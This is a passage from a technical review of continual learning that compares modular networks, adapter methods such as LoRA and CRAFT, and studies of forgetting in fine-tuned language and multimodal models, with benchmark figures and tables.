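Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe each task by a vector of changes to a shared set of base weights, which come from the first task:

weights for task k = base weights + weighted average of stored vectors + new vector for task k

The agent learns the new vector and the weights of the average together. When the store exceeds a limit, the method replaces the two most similar vectors with their average, so the stored knowledge stops growing. The sum produces a single ordinary network, so choosing an action takes the same time however many tasks came before.

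Over the same three sequences, progressive networks averaged 0.75 in final success and 0.50 in forward transfer, compared with 0.72 and 0.47 for CompoNet in the same runs. On the robot tasks, progressive networks had a forward transfer of −0.003. Training from scratch scored 0.42 on those tasks, about the same as both methods, so neither kind of link improved on separate networks there.

The high final success seems to depend on using each task's own weights. When Hu and colleagues ran only the last policy on all the earlier tasks, average success was 0.40. Averaging two vectors also loses the exact weights of both tasks, so keeping every old skill intact requires storing a full set of weights for each one, and storage grows with T again.

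### Sharing frozen weights only between similar tasks

*TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarity between tasks to decide when they should share a network. Its agents learn from recordings of expert play. Each task uses a sparse subset of a network's weights, which is frozen after training, and a later task can include frozen weights in its own subset. Before training on a new task, the method measures how well each old subset predicts the expert's actions on that task, or how similar the network's internal activity is on the old and new tasks. If the best match is close enough, the new task uses that copy of the network. Otherwise it gets a new copy.

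On five Atari games, no version of TSN-Affinity forgot anything. Separate networks averaged 88.5% of the target score across the games, and the best versions of TSN-Affinity averaged 89.7% with four copies of the network and 89.6% with five. The five-copy version had one network per game, so it reused nothing.

Forcing more sharing usually lowered the score. With a looser threshold that left only two copies, the average fell to 81.9%, mainly because the score on the last game, Centipede, dropped from 117 to 67. Żurek and colleagues had frozen every old weight, so this drop is a case of earlier learning hurting a later game. A still looser threshold, also with two copies, gave 88.5%, and repeated runs of the best version ranged from 82.2% to 89.7%, so the differences between versions are not very reliable.

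Results were similar on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The best version used three copies for the three tasks and ended an average of 0.67 points from the target reward. Separate networks ended an average of 0.60 points away, calculated from the scores Żurek and colleagues list.

### Knowing which task it is

A progressive network keeps every skill, but someone has to specify which column to use. CompoNet requires a signal when the task changes, so that it can add a module, and a label for the current task. TSN-Affinity selects a copy automatically during training but still requires the task label at test time. Its action score couldn't replace the label, because it compares predictions with an expert's actions, which aren't available at test time. The score based on internal activity requires only observations, so it might replace the label, but Żurek and colleagues did not test this.

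Progress & Compress needs less information because its penalty treats all the old tasks alike. It must know when a task changes but not which task has arrived, and Schwarz and colleagues suggest that a shift in the rewards could often reveal the change.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, under which an agent should work within fixed limits on storage, weights and computation, and decide from its own experience when to add, reuse or release capacity. When tasks share structure, its size should grow more slowly than the number of tasks. The paper reviews progressive networks, CompoNet and several methods that search for modules to reuse, and finds that none meets all these requirements.

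## Choosing which modules to reuse: modular networks on controlled task streams

A progressive network links each new task to every earlier one, related or not. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) describes a method that chooses which modules to reuse. It divides an image network into seven modules, ordered from input to output, and keeps a library of trained modules for each position. A task's network is a path that takes one module from each position. For a new task, a path can combine frozen modules from the library with new, randomly initialized ones, so related tasks can share some layers and keep their own versions of others.

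### Why the search is hard

The second task can use either the module from task 1 or a new one at each of the seven positions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 paths. If the first five tasks share no modules, the sixth has six choices at each position and 6⁷ = 279,936 paths. By the hundredth task there could be 100⁷, or a hundred trillion. The only sure way to evaluate a path with new modules is to train it.

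Veniat and colleagues restrict the search in two ways. First, every path must use old modules up to some position and new ones after it, which suits tasks that share similar images but need different answers. This still leaves 97,656 paths for the sixth task, because the old modules could come from different tasks. Second, all the old modules must come from the path of the earlier task most similar to the new one. That leaves eight paths, from all old to all new, however many tasks came before.

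Their method, MNTDP, handles a new task in five steps:

1. Run the new task's images through every earlier task's network and record the features just before the head.
2. Label each image by a vote of its five nearest neighbours among those features. The earlier task whose features give the highest accuracy counts as the most similar. This step needs no training and no old data.
3. Take that task's path and add a new, random module at each position.
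4. Train the seven paths that contain new modules, each with its own copies of them, and leave the old modules unchanged.
5. Keep the path with the best accuracy on held-out validation images, freeze its new modules, add them to the library and store the path under the task's number.

At test time, the method uses the task number to look up the path. The seven candidates can train in parallel, but the method still used about five times as much computation as separate networks on short streams of tasks. Another version samples one path at a time and lets paths share their new modules. It used a quarter of the computation, but its average accuracy was five points lower.

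### The CTrL benchmark

Standard benchmarks could not show whether this search works. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, MNTDP trained an almost entirely separate network for each task, because the tasks were distinct and each had plenty of data. Veniat and colleagues therefore built CTrL (Continual Transfer Learning), a set of five short task streams that each test one ability. In four of them, a version of the first task returns after four unrelated tasks.

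| Stream | First task | Last task |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | Photographs, 4,000 examples | Same task, 400 examples |
| More data | Photographs, 400 examples | Same task, 4,000 examples |
| Changed inputs | Digits on a coloured background, 4,000 examples | Same digits, different background colour, 50 examples |
| Changed outputs | Photographs, 4,000 examples | Same classes with their label numbers shuffled, 400 examples |
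| Unrelated tasks | Digits, 400 examples | Photographs, 4,000 examples |

The next table gives accuracy on the last task, in per cent, with separate networks as the baseline for forward transfer. The last two rows cover all tasks in all five streams, and the number of weights is the reported memory divided by four bytes per weight.

| | Separate networks | One network, fine-tuned | Progressive network | MNTDP |
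|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data | 36 | 37 | 65 | 72 |
| More data | 71 | 58 | 54 | 72 |
| Changed inputs | 60 | 57 | 70 | 62 |
| Changed outputs | 37 | 36 | 62 | 70 |
| Unrelated tasks | 71 | 57 | 56 | 70 |
| Average accuracy | 58 | 19 | 57 | 64 |
| Weights (millions) | 3.5 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 2.9 |

### Gains where there was something to gain

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* that earlier tasks can help a new task only if it has headroom, which they measure as the accuracy the new task would gain from ten times as much of its own data. On one 15-task benchmark for a small language model, the extra data added only 2 points on average. None of the fourteen ways of reusing old weights improved accuracy there, even with the best source task picked in hindsight.

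The less-data stream allows the same measurement. A network trained on 4,000 examples scores 72% and one trained on 400 scores 36%, so the headroom is 36 points. MNTDP gained all 36. It also gained all 33 points on the changed-outputs stream, by reusing the first task's path and training only a new head. Progressive networks gained 29 points on the less-data stream and 25 on the changed-outputs stream.

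On the more-data and unrelated streams, the earlier tasks had little to offer, so the aim was to avoid harm. The fine-tuned and progressive networks both ended 13 to 17 points below a separate network. MNTDP stayed within a point of it because its candidates always include an all-new path, which the validation test can pick. A progressive network has no such option, and Veniat and colleagues attribute its lower score to links to irrelevant modules. The validation test is less reliable when data are scarce. Some tasks in the benchmark's long stream have only 15 validation images, so one image shifts the score by almost 7 points. For these tasks, the researchers added altered copies of each image to make the choice more reliable.

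MNTDP's search failed when the inputs changed, because it never tries a path with a new module in front of old ones. A network that kept all its old layers frozen and trained only a new first layer reached 95%, so most of the first task's knowledge was reusable. The network with a new first layer reached only 25% when the outputs changed instead, and one with only a new head reached only 29% on unrelated tasks.

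MNTDP also depends on finding the right earlier task. When Veniat and colleagues picked the old path at random, accuracy on the returning task fell by about 20 points on the less-data stream and 30 on the changed-outputs stream, and the method stopped sharing modules. Dividing the network into three large modules instead of seven lowered accuracy on the changed-outputs task by 9 points, while a finer division made no difference.

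### When the library grows more slowly than the tasks

On the six-task streams, the progressive network had 21 times as many weights as a single network because it used six columns and 15 sets of links. MNTDP had about a fifth fewer weights than separate networks. The reduction was small because most tasks in a short stream are unrelated.

CTrL's long stream has 100 tasks. Each is a five-way classification task drawn from one of a handful of image collections, with either thousands of training examples or only 25. Half of the first 33 tasks have only 25 examples, as do all of the last 34. MNTDP averaged 75% accuracy with 25.5 million weights, compared with 57% for separate networks with 60.9 million. A single fine-tuned network ended at 20%. Veniat and colleagues report only the methods that fit in memory, and their results don't include progressive networks. Based on the number of pairwise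 links, a progressive network would have needed about 3 billion weights.

MNTDP's library grew to the size of 42 networks for 100 tasks, and training took seven times the computation of training a separate network for each task. The stream made reuse easier because the same few datasets kept recurring, and because the tasks in the last third had so little data that training many new weights would seldom have helped. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and on ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of digit images, the library grew as fast as a set of separate networks. It grows more slowly than that only if later tasks can share modules with earlier ones. However large the library gets, MNTDP runs only one path of 0.6 million weights for any given task.

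### Old modules in new combinations

*A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (Valkov et al., 2023) introduces PICLE, a method that also searches the paths MNTDP excludes. PICLE can combine modules from different old tasks and put new modules in front of old ones.

For paths that begin with old modules, PICLE stores a compact statistical summary of each module's training inputs. It builds the path one position at a time, choosing the module whose training inputs most resemble those it would receive on the new task, with a preference for modules whose original task went well. This comparison doesn't work for paths that end with old modules, because the untrained modules before them would output noise. For these paths, PICLE trains a few and predicts how well the others would do, assuming that two stacks of old modules that compute similar functions will perform about equally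 well. The number of networks it trains per task does not grow with the module library.

Valkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, BELL, in which each task is a yes-or-no question about two images, such as whether both show a number below 5. Each task has a recognition part and a rule part, so a later task can reuse the recognition part of one earlier task and the rule part of another. In one stream, the last task combined parts this way and came with few examples. On that task, MNTDP gained 11 points over a separate network and PICLE gained 46. When an old rule applied to a new kind of image, MNTDP gained 10 points and PICLE gained 22.

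On CTrL's changed-inputs stream, PICLE gained 16 points and MNTDP gained none. These runs used a different network from the one Veniat and colleagues used. On the 100 tasks, PICLE averaged 69.7%, MNTDP 65.6% and separate networks 55.0%.

### What the guarantee against forgetting requires

Like progressive networks, MNTDP needs the task label at test time. In *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) tested MNTDP without the label by running each image through every task's path and keeping the most confident answer. Average accuracy over the five short streams fell from about 65% to 38%. Accuracy on old tasks also dropped by 3 to 16 points as new ones arrived, even though no old weight had changed, because each new path could be wrongly chosen for images from old tasks.

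Their own method, LMC, gives each module a small companion network that reconstructs the module's input from its output. A low reconstruction error means the input is familiar to that module. Each layer averages its modules' outputs, giving more weight to modules that find the input familiar, and adds a new module when the input is unfamiliar to all of them. Without task labels, LMC scored between 62% and 69% on four of the streams, about as well as MNTDP with labels. On the changed-outputs stream it scored 55%, compared with 66% for MNTDP with labels. The first and last tasks in that stream conflict in the same way as the contradictory task in the two-weight model, because their photographs look alike but need different label numbers. Nothing in an image shows which numbering applies.

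Choosing modules by familiarity also gets harder as the library grows. On the 100 tasks, LMC reached 63.9% with 32 modules, even though this version still used the label to pick the head. With 98 modules, its accuracy dropped to about 61%. MNTDP reached 68.9% with 142 modules, while separate networks of the same design would need 400. *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) describes a system that detects returning tasks itself to avoid adding duplicate modules. It does this by passing the data through every existing module's router, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of modules. The design also gives up some forward transfer for stability.

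Freezing a module is also not enough if the layers that feed it keep changing. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested world models, which predict a robot's next observation from its current observation and action. Each sequence of robot-arm tasks ended with one that combined the earlier ones. For example, one sequence was picking up a cube, placing a cube, then doing both. For each task, their modular model added three new modules, froze the old ones and used a router to mix them all.

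However, the network that turned camera images into inputs for these modules kept training, so the frozen modules' inputs drifted. To remove the drift, Zhou and colleagues also tried pretraining the image network on demonstrations of every task and then freezing it, which isn't possible for a robot that doesn't know its future tasks. The modular model balanced reuse against forgetting better than monolithic models protected by replay, elastic weight consolidation or PackNet, but no model both reused old skills fully and kept them.

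### Why old tasks stay as they were

Freezing an old task's path and modules prevents later training from harming performance on that task, but also from improving it. In the more-data stream, MNTDP learns the first task from 400 examples and reaches 37% accuracy. When the same task returns with 4,000 examples, it reaches 72%. The library now holds a network almost twice as accurate on task 1, but MNTDP still uses the old path when given the label for task 1. Assigning the label to the new path would fix this, but the method can't check that the new path is better without the old data. Keeping a few examples from each task would make the check possible.

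Valkov and colleagues found no backward transfer in any of the five modular methods they tested. A single network trained with replay can sometimes improve on earlier tasks. It gained 3.8 points on them on average in Ostapenko and colleagues' runs on the more-data stream, but lost 7 points in Veniat and colleagues' runs.

LMC without task labels also improved old tasks on this stream, by 2.3 points, even though its old modules were frozen. It stores no fixed path for each task, so images from the first task could go to the modules and head that had trained on more data. The gain is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, but it suggests that choosing better among frozen modules can improve an old task when the task's path can change.

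### Reopening the last layer of similar tasks

In *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim for positive transfer to both earlier and later tasks. Their method, ETCL, keeps all tasks in one network. Each task uses a subset of the weights, usually 40% or 50% of each layer, which are frozen after training on that task. A later task's subset can include frozen weights, and the task label selects the subset at test time.

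ETCL first looks for old tasks similar to the new one. It passes 5% of the new data through the trained network and an untrained copy, and compares the main directions of the features with those stored for each old task. An old task counts as similar if it is closer to the new one in the trained network than in the untrained one by more than a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each stream.

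To help the new task, ETCL also runs its data through the subset of the most similar old task. It adds the resulting gradient, once, to the new task's own. These gradients adjust the scores that determine which weights join the subset, so the addition pushes the choice toward weights that the old task found useful. To help old tasks, ETCL reopens only their classification layer and pulls the heads of similar tasks toward each other:

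loss = error on the new task + average of (1 − cosine similarity between an old head and the new one)

Gradient projection limits the damage that these changes could do to the old tasks. Below the heads, the old weights stay frozen.

| Type of stream | Separate networks (%) | ETCL (%) | Forward transfer (points) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks (average of four) | 73.3 | 84.3 | +10.6 | +1.1 |
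| Mixed tasks (average of two) | 71.0 | 73.6 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Dissimilar tasks (average of five) | 80.1 | 80.9 | – | 0.0 |

In the similar streams, every task is the same problem for a different person, such as recognizing which character a given writer wrote or whether a given celebrity is smiling. Almost all of the gain on these streams came from earlier tasks helping later ones. On the ten dissimilar CIFAR-100 tasks, ETCL ended 2.2 points below separate networks.

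Gradient alignment contributed little on the similar streams, where removing it lowered performance by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Replacing the distance measure in the similarity test with Euclidean distance lowered performance by 4 to 10 points. Removing the step meant for old tasks lowered it by 9 to 13 points, far more than the 1 point of backward transfer the step was supposed to produce, so the step must also affect how well the network learns new tasks.

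Wang and colleagues support the design with a bound on the error that a model makes on a new task:

error on the new task ≤ error on the old task + difference between their inputs + difference between their correct answers

They conclude that the last two terms must be zero to rule out harm. An upper bound can't establish that, because the error can be small even when the bound is large. On CTrL's changed-inputs stream, the network with a new first layer gained 35 points from the old task even though the inputs differed. The comparison also leaves out joint training, which would be a strong reference on streams where the question is the same in every task.

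## Language models fine-tuned on one task after another

Developers usually start by pretraining a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of text. They then fine-tune it for a particular purpose by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning several times in a row is continual learning, and it can damage abilities the model gained in pretraining or in earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

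LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the commonest kind of adapter. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

adapted weights = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins. Engineers can train a new adapter for each task, each a small module, or keep training the same adapter, which then acts like a small monolithic network on top of a frozen one.

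### Text, then images, then text again

In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, a model that writes text and generates images. Its shared network feeds a text head and an image head. They applied the LoRA adapter only to the shared network and kept both heads frozen.

They measured text ability by perplexity:

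perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

An adapter that hardly needs to change can't cause much forgetting, so the researchers chose material that the base model handled badly. Training on Welsh Wikipedia cut Welsh perplexity from 40.7 to 9.6 without worsening performance on general English, multiple-choice knowledge questions or questions about pictures. Training on anime images alone raised English perplexity only from 13.71 to 13.78.

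The researchers then trained the same adapter for three rounds in a row, in two orders, with the image style always in the middle.

| Stage | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | General English perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 |
| Order A, after Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 |
| Order A, after images | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 |
| Order A, after medicine | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 |
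| Order B, after medicine | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.87 |
| Order B, after images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| Order B, after Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.37 |

The image round was harmless on its own but destroyed the model's text ability when it followed a text round. In order A, the model continued an English prompt with only blank space, though it still drew pictures in the new style. In order B, Welsh perplexity exceeded the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is worse than giving every token the same probability.

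All the measured harm was to what the model had learned earlier. The last text round reached about the same perplexity as the same training started from the base model (8.67 in both cases for medicine, 9.64 against 9.56 for Welsh), so three rounds caused no visible loss of plasticity. Sharing weights between text and images brought almost no benefit. Learning Welsh from text closed only 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts in image generation.

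Colasurdo and colleagues trace the collapse to the training loss. During an image round, the loss depends only on image outputs. Its penalty for moving away from the base model's output probabilities also applies only to those outputs, so the text outputs could drift without raising the loss. When the researchers repeated the image round of order A with the same penalty on text outputs too, English perplexity ended at 13.53 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the image style as well as before. When they instead cut the learning rate to a fifth, Welsh perplexity still rose to 669 and the model learned much less of the style.

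The missing penalty can't be the whole cause, because the image round did no harm when it started from the base model, also without the penalty. One possible cause is the adapter's product form, BA. In a new adapter B is zero, so changes to A have no effect at first. After a text round, B already writes into features that the text head uses, so any change to A passes through to them. Colasurdo and colleagues suggest experiments that could test such explanations, such as merging each round into the base weights or starting from a random adapter whose product is not zero. They used one model of one size and repeated only the image rounds with a second random start. The repeats gave English perplexities of 270 and 1,679, so the collapse is reproducible but its size varies widely.

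### Erased or out of reach

The adapter had blocked access to general English without erasing it. The frozen base weights still contained it, so switching the adapter off would have restored it at once. The last text round also brought it back to normal, but the penalty in that round pulled the text outputs toward the base model's, so the recovery does not mean that the adapter itself had retained English.

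Welsh fared differently because the model had learned most of it in the adapter. At the end of order A, Welsh perplexity was 40.80, about the same as before any Welsh training. Penalising changes to the text outputs during the image round hadn't preserved the Welsh either. Perplexity after that round was 168.8, far below 4,634 but still four times the base model's, because a penalty that compares the adapter with the base model can't protect Welsh the base model hadn't learned. In order B, some of the medical training survived. Medical perplexity ended at 10.91, between the 8.67 the model had reached and the base model's 12.8. Welsh training alone had lowered it to 12.07, so some of the remaining gain may come from the later round.

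Perplexity alone doesn't show whether the model would relearn Welsh faster than it first learned it, which is the test that Hetherington and Seidenberg used on early networks. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on artificial sequences generated by rules at several levels. Fine-tuning suppressed some of the rules, and the researchers then retrained the network on the original sequences. After short fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network learned them, but after long fine-tuning it lost this advantage. The exception was the lowest-level rules, which a new network learned in very few steps. The fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression.

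Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a small language model can partly recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They trained the model on biographies of two sets of invented people, A and B. The details (hometowns, employers and so on) for set A came from one half of a list, and those for set B came from the other half. Then they fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's half. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

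The collapse happens because training on each new fact pushes the weights in the same direction. The names and questions share a structure, so a weight change that favours set B's half of the answers for the new people favours it for everyone. The internal representations of the old facts shift together, and the model scores set B's answers above set A's. But the facts stay distinct from one another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

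The recovery depends on a normalization layer, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part that distinguishes one person from another therefore shrinks. This does little harm until the model has learned the individual facts about the new people. Correct answers then depend on that part, so training reverses the shift. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which keep building up.

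Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Recall of old facts recovered on its own when the new facts concerned invented people with random answers. It never recovered when the new facts concerned real products, because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. For both kinds of new fact, removing only the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

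Janus-Pro's collapse looks similar. After the image round, the model put 84% of its probability on a line break where the base model had put 36% on the right word. Removing the strongest direction of the image round's update would show whether one common shift caused the collapse. Such a shift would not explain why the model's Welsh was still lost after its text outputs had recovered.

### Damage in the head and damage below it

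Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites several studies that found the strongest interference in a network's last layers. The earlier layers keep enough information about old tasks that retraining the head can restore performance on those tasks fairly easily.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze one part of a language model at a time while training it on new text, mainly Korean, to find where forgetting occurs. The output head has one row of weights for each token. Freezing the head weights with the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to tokens the new text rarely uses, reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models without slowing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the layers below reduced it by only 0.4% to 12%.

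Rare tokens suffer because each time a token is not the answer, training lowers its score slightly. For a token that never appears, these changes always point the same way. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the fraction is 0.99, so the weight takes an almost full-sized step even though its gradient is tiny. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the head alone reduces the fraction to 0.01. This change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight models tested. It didn't help the smallest model, which collapsed at its usual learning rate.

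Where forgetting occurs in the network depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models already knew, freezing the whole head removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two models, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%. Editing the head's drifted rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, perhaps because the layers below had adjusted to the drifting head during training.

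In the Janus-Pro experiment, both heads were frozen, so all the damage occurred in the shared network that feeds them.

### Do scale and pretraining make interference milder?

Lampinen argues that continual learning researchers drew overly pessimistic conclusions from small networks trained on many tasks. Developers train large language models in stages with very different data, from raw text to instructions to reinforcement learning, which would not work if each stage badly damaged the abilities from the one before. Lampinen points to evidence that wider networks have sparser gradients that overlap less between tasks, and that pretraining reduces forgetting more in larger models. Lampinen concludes that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference and loss of plasticity but have not eliminated them.

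Lampinen is also one of the researchers behind Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), *Why Larger Models Learn More*, which examines how rare tasks survive in training data dominated by common ones. In their theory, a simple network trained on a mixture of tasks learns features in order of usefulness:

usefulness = share of the data from the task × strength of the feature

For example, suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and each task has features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The common task's features have usefulness 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's have 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. A network with room for two features uses both on the common task, and more data won't change that. A network with room for three also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

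A second experiment tested how long the networks remember a rare task. The researchers withheld it for up to 1,280 training steps, then gave the networks a batch large enough to keep its overall share of the data the same. Small networks learned something from each batch and forgot it before the next. Larger networks had already fitted the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak gradients, and the rare task's features built up from batch to batch. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights showed the same pattern when the researchers added new tasks to their pretraining text. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their gradients conflicted less.

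Results for large models that control robots also support Lampinen. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that plain sequential fine-tuning with reinforcement learning caused little forgetting in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Supervised training raises the probability of each example answer, even if the pretrained model gave it a very low probability. Reinforcement learning trains on actions generated by the model, so it keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and cites earlier work on language models in which pretraining reduced forgetting without eliminating it. In contrast, the robot policies that Ahn and colleagues trained from scratch with SAC lost about half of their success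 to forgetting on the Hard sequence.

Evidence on whether model size alone affects forgetting is mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large language models after several kinds of fine-tuning and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. The clearest exception was the ability to cite sources, which smaller models lost more often. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study in which larger models forgot more subject knowledge and reasoning.

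Janus-Pro's results only partly fit the argument. The model is large and pretrained, and a single round of fine-tuning did almost no harm to its other abilities. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, one of the standard precautions that Lampinen mentions, also protected its general English through the image round. Without that penalty, neither size nor pretraining prevented the collapse, and nothing the researchers tried preserved its Welsh. These results may differ from those of the pretraining experiments because a rare task in a pretraining mixture keeps coming back, so a large network only has to remember it until its next appearance. In sequential fine-tuning, an old task may never return. The new task is also poorly fitted at the start, so its gradients are strong just when the old skill is unprotected.

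### One shared adapter, one per task, or some of each

*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of sharing a single adapter among eight tasks, including classification, summarization, code and arithmetic. Instead of LoRA, it used adapters called interventions, which leave all the model's weights frozen and edit its internal representations in a few directions. Training a single intervention on all eight tasks in turn led to average forgetting of 33.1 points in a language model of about a billion weights. A penalty for drifting from the previous state reduced this to 12.8 points. The tasks need answers in different formats, and the same edits had to work for all of them.

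CRAFT lets only similar tasks share. For each new task, it takes these steps:

1. Train a temporary intervention on the new task for a short time.
2. Compare its output probabilities with those of each existing shared intervention, using stored prompts from the old tasks.
3. Join the closest shared intervention if the distance is small enough, or start a new one.
4. Train on the new task with a penalty for drifting from the shared intervention's previous outputs.
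5. Merge the result into the shared intervention, with less weight the further the outputs drifted.

The weight in step 5 is 0.6 / (0.6 + drift), so a task whose outputs drifted by 0.6 gets a weight of one half, and one whose outputs drifted by 2.4 gets a weight of one fifth. Each task also has its own small intervention in the deepest layers.

With the same model, CRAFT formed three shared interventions for the eight tasks. Four tasks that require a short label or a number shared one, while meeting summaries had their own. Average forgetting fell to 2.4 points, and the final score was 14.3 points higher than with a single penalised intervention. In a separate test, forgetting on tasks that shared an intervention with a later task was 1.9 points with both the penalty and the weighted merge, 21.6 without the penalty, and 13.7 with the penalty but no weighting.

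Over 15 tasks, CRAFT stored 6.4 million weights, compared with 15.7 million for one intervention per task and 12.8 million for one LoRA adapter per task. Eleven tasks joined an existing intervention, which raised forgetting to 4.3 points but also improved scores on some earlier tasks. For example, the score on an opinion-detection task rose from 51 to 56 after a later task about central-bank statements joined its intervention. On the eight tasks, CRAFT's final score was 3.3 points higher than that of the strongest LoRA-based method with the small model, but only 0.2 points higher with a 7-billion-weight model, which is within run-to-run variation.

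CRAFT identifies the task from the model's representations of the first prompts, and it identified every task correctly in the eight-task test. The method requires prompts to arrive grouped by task.

Giving each task its own adapter doesn't prevent forgetting if all the adapters stay active. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) starts from SD-LoRA, a method that adds all the adapters to the frozen weights for every input because inputs come without task labels. A later adapter therefore changes the model's answers on earlier tasks.

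LiteLoRA trains an adapter for each new task as usual, then freezes it and trains only an on-off switch for it, with a small penalty for leaving the switch on. If the model can solve the task well enough with the earlier adapters, the switch turns off and the method deletes the new adapter. Dieudonné and colleagues tested LiteLoRA on a pretrained image classifier, not a language model, with three task orders for each dataset.

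| Dataset | Tasks | Adapters kept, by order | Accuracy compared with one per task (points) | Forgetting compared with one per task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5, 8, 7 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −1.3, +0.2, +0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 20 | 6, 14, 13 | +0.9, +0.2, +1.6 | −2.0, +2.6, +1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 6, 7, 6 | +0.4, +0.1, +0.4 | −2.4, −0.4, −1.4 |

LiteLoRA used 20% to 70% fewer adapters and was slightly more accurate in all nine comparisons. Forgetting increased in four of them, so using fewer adapters didn't reliably reduce interference. All the tasks in each test come from a single image collection, which makes reuse easier. The method evaluates each adapter only on the task it was made for, and Dieudonné and colleagues warn that a later task might need features from an adapter that the method has already deleted.

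### Tasks chosen because their gradients conflict

Most benchmarks group tasks by topic or answer format, without checking whether the tasks interfere with each other. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, searched all 1.4 million or so possible sets of five from 46 language tasks for those whose gradients pointed in the most opposed directions. They built three sequences from these sets.

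They also proposed a remedy, SLICE, which sets an adapter's starting weights. It measures the new task's gradient and the old tasks' gradient on small samples, removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one, and starts the adapter in the main directions of what remains. It needs old data only at the start of each task. The table shows results for plain LoRA and for the version of SLICE that removes the whole conflicting part.

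| Sequence | Chosen for conflict | Forgetting, plain LoRA | Final score, plain LoRA | Final score, SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 1 | No | −0.8 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Standard 2 | No | 9.8 | 9.0 | 31.6 |
| TRACE | No | −0.1 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| Opposed 1 | Yes | 14.7 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| Opposed 2 | Yes | 1.4 | 25.1 | 14.2 |
| Opposed 3 | Yes | 22.0 | 4.3 | 16.6 |

Plain LoRA forgot the most on two of the sequences chosen for conflict, but it forgot very little on Opposed 2, even less than on the second standard sequence. SLICE helped greatly on Opposed 1 and Opposed 3 but lowered the final score on Opposed 2 by 10.9 points, though Pasquali and colleagues describe its gains as consistent. One likely reason is that two tasks can conflict at the first step and still have a common solution, like the compatible pair in the two-weight model. Steering the adapter away from the conflict may then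 only make that solution harder to reach.

### When pretrained knowledge gets in the way

Old knowledge can also make a new task harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model learns a new task better if it unlearns something else at the same time. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on five question-answering tasks: mathematics, elementary science, sentiment, dentistry and psychology.

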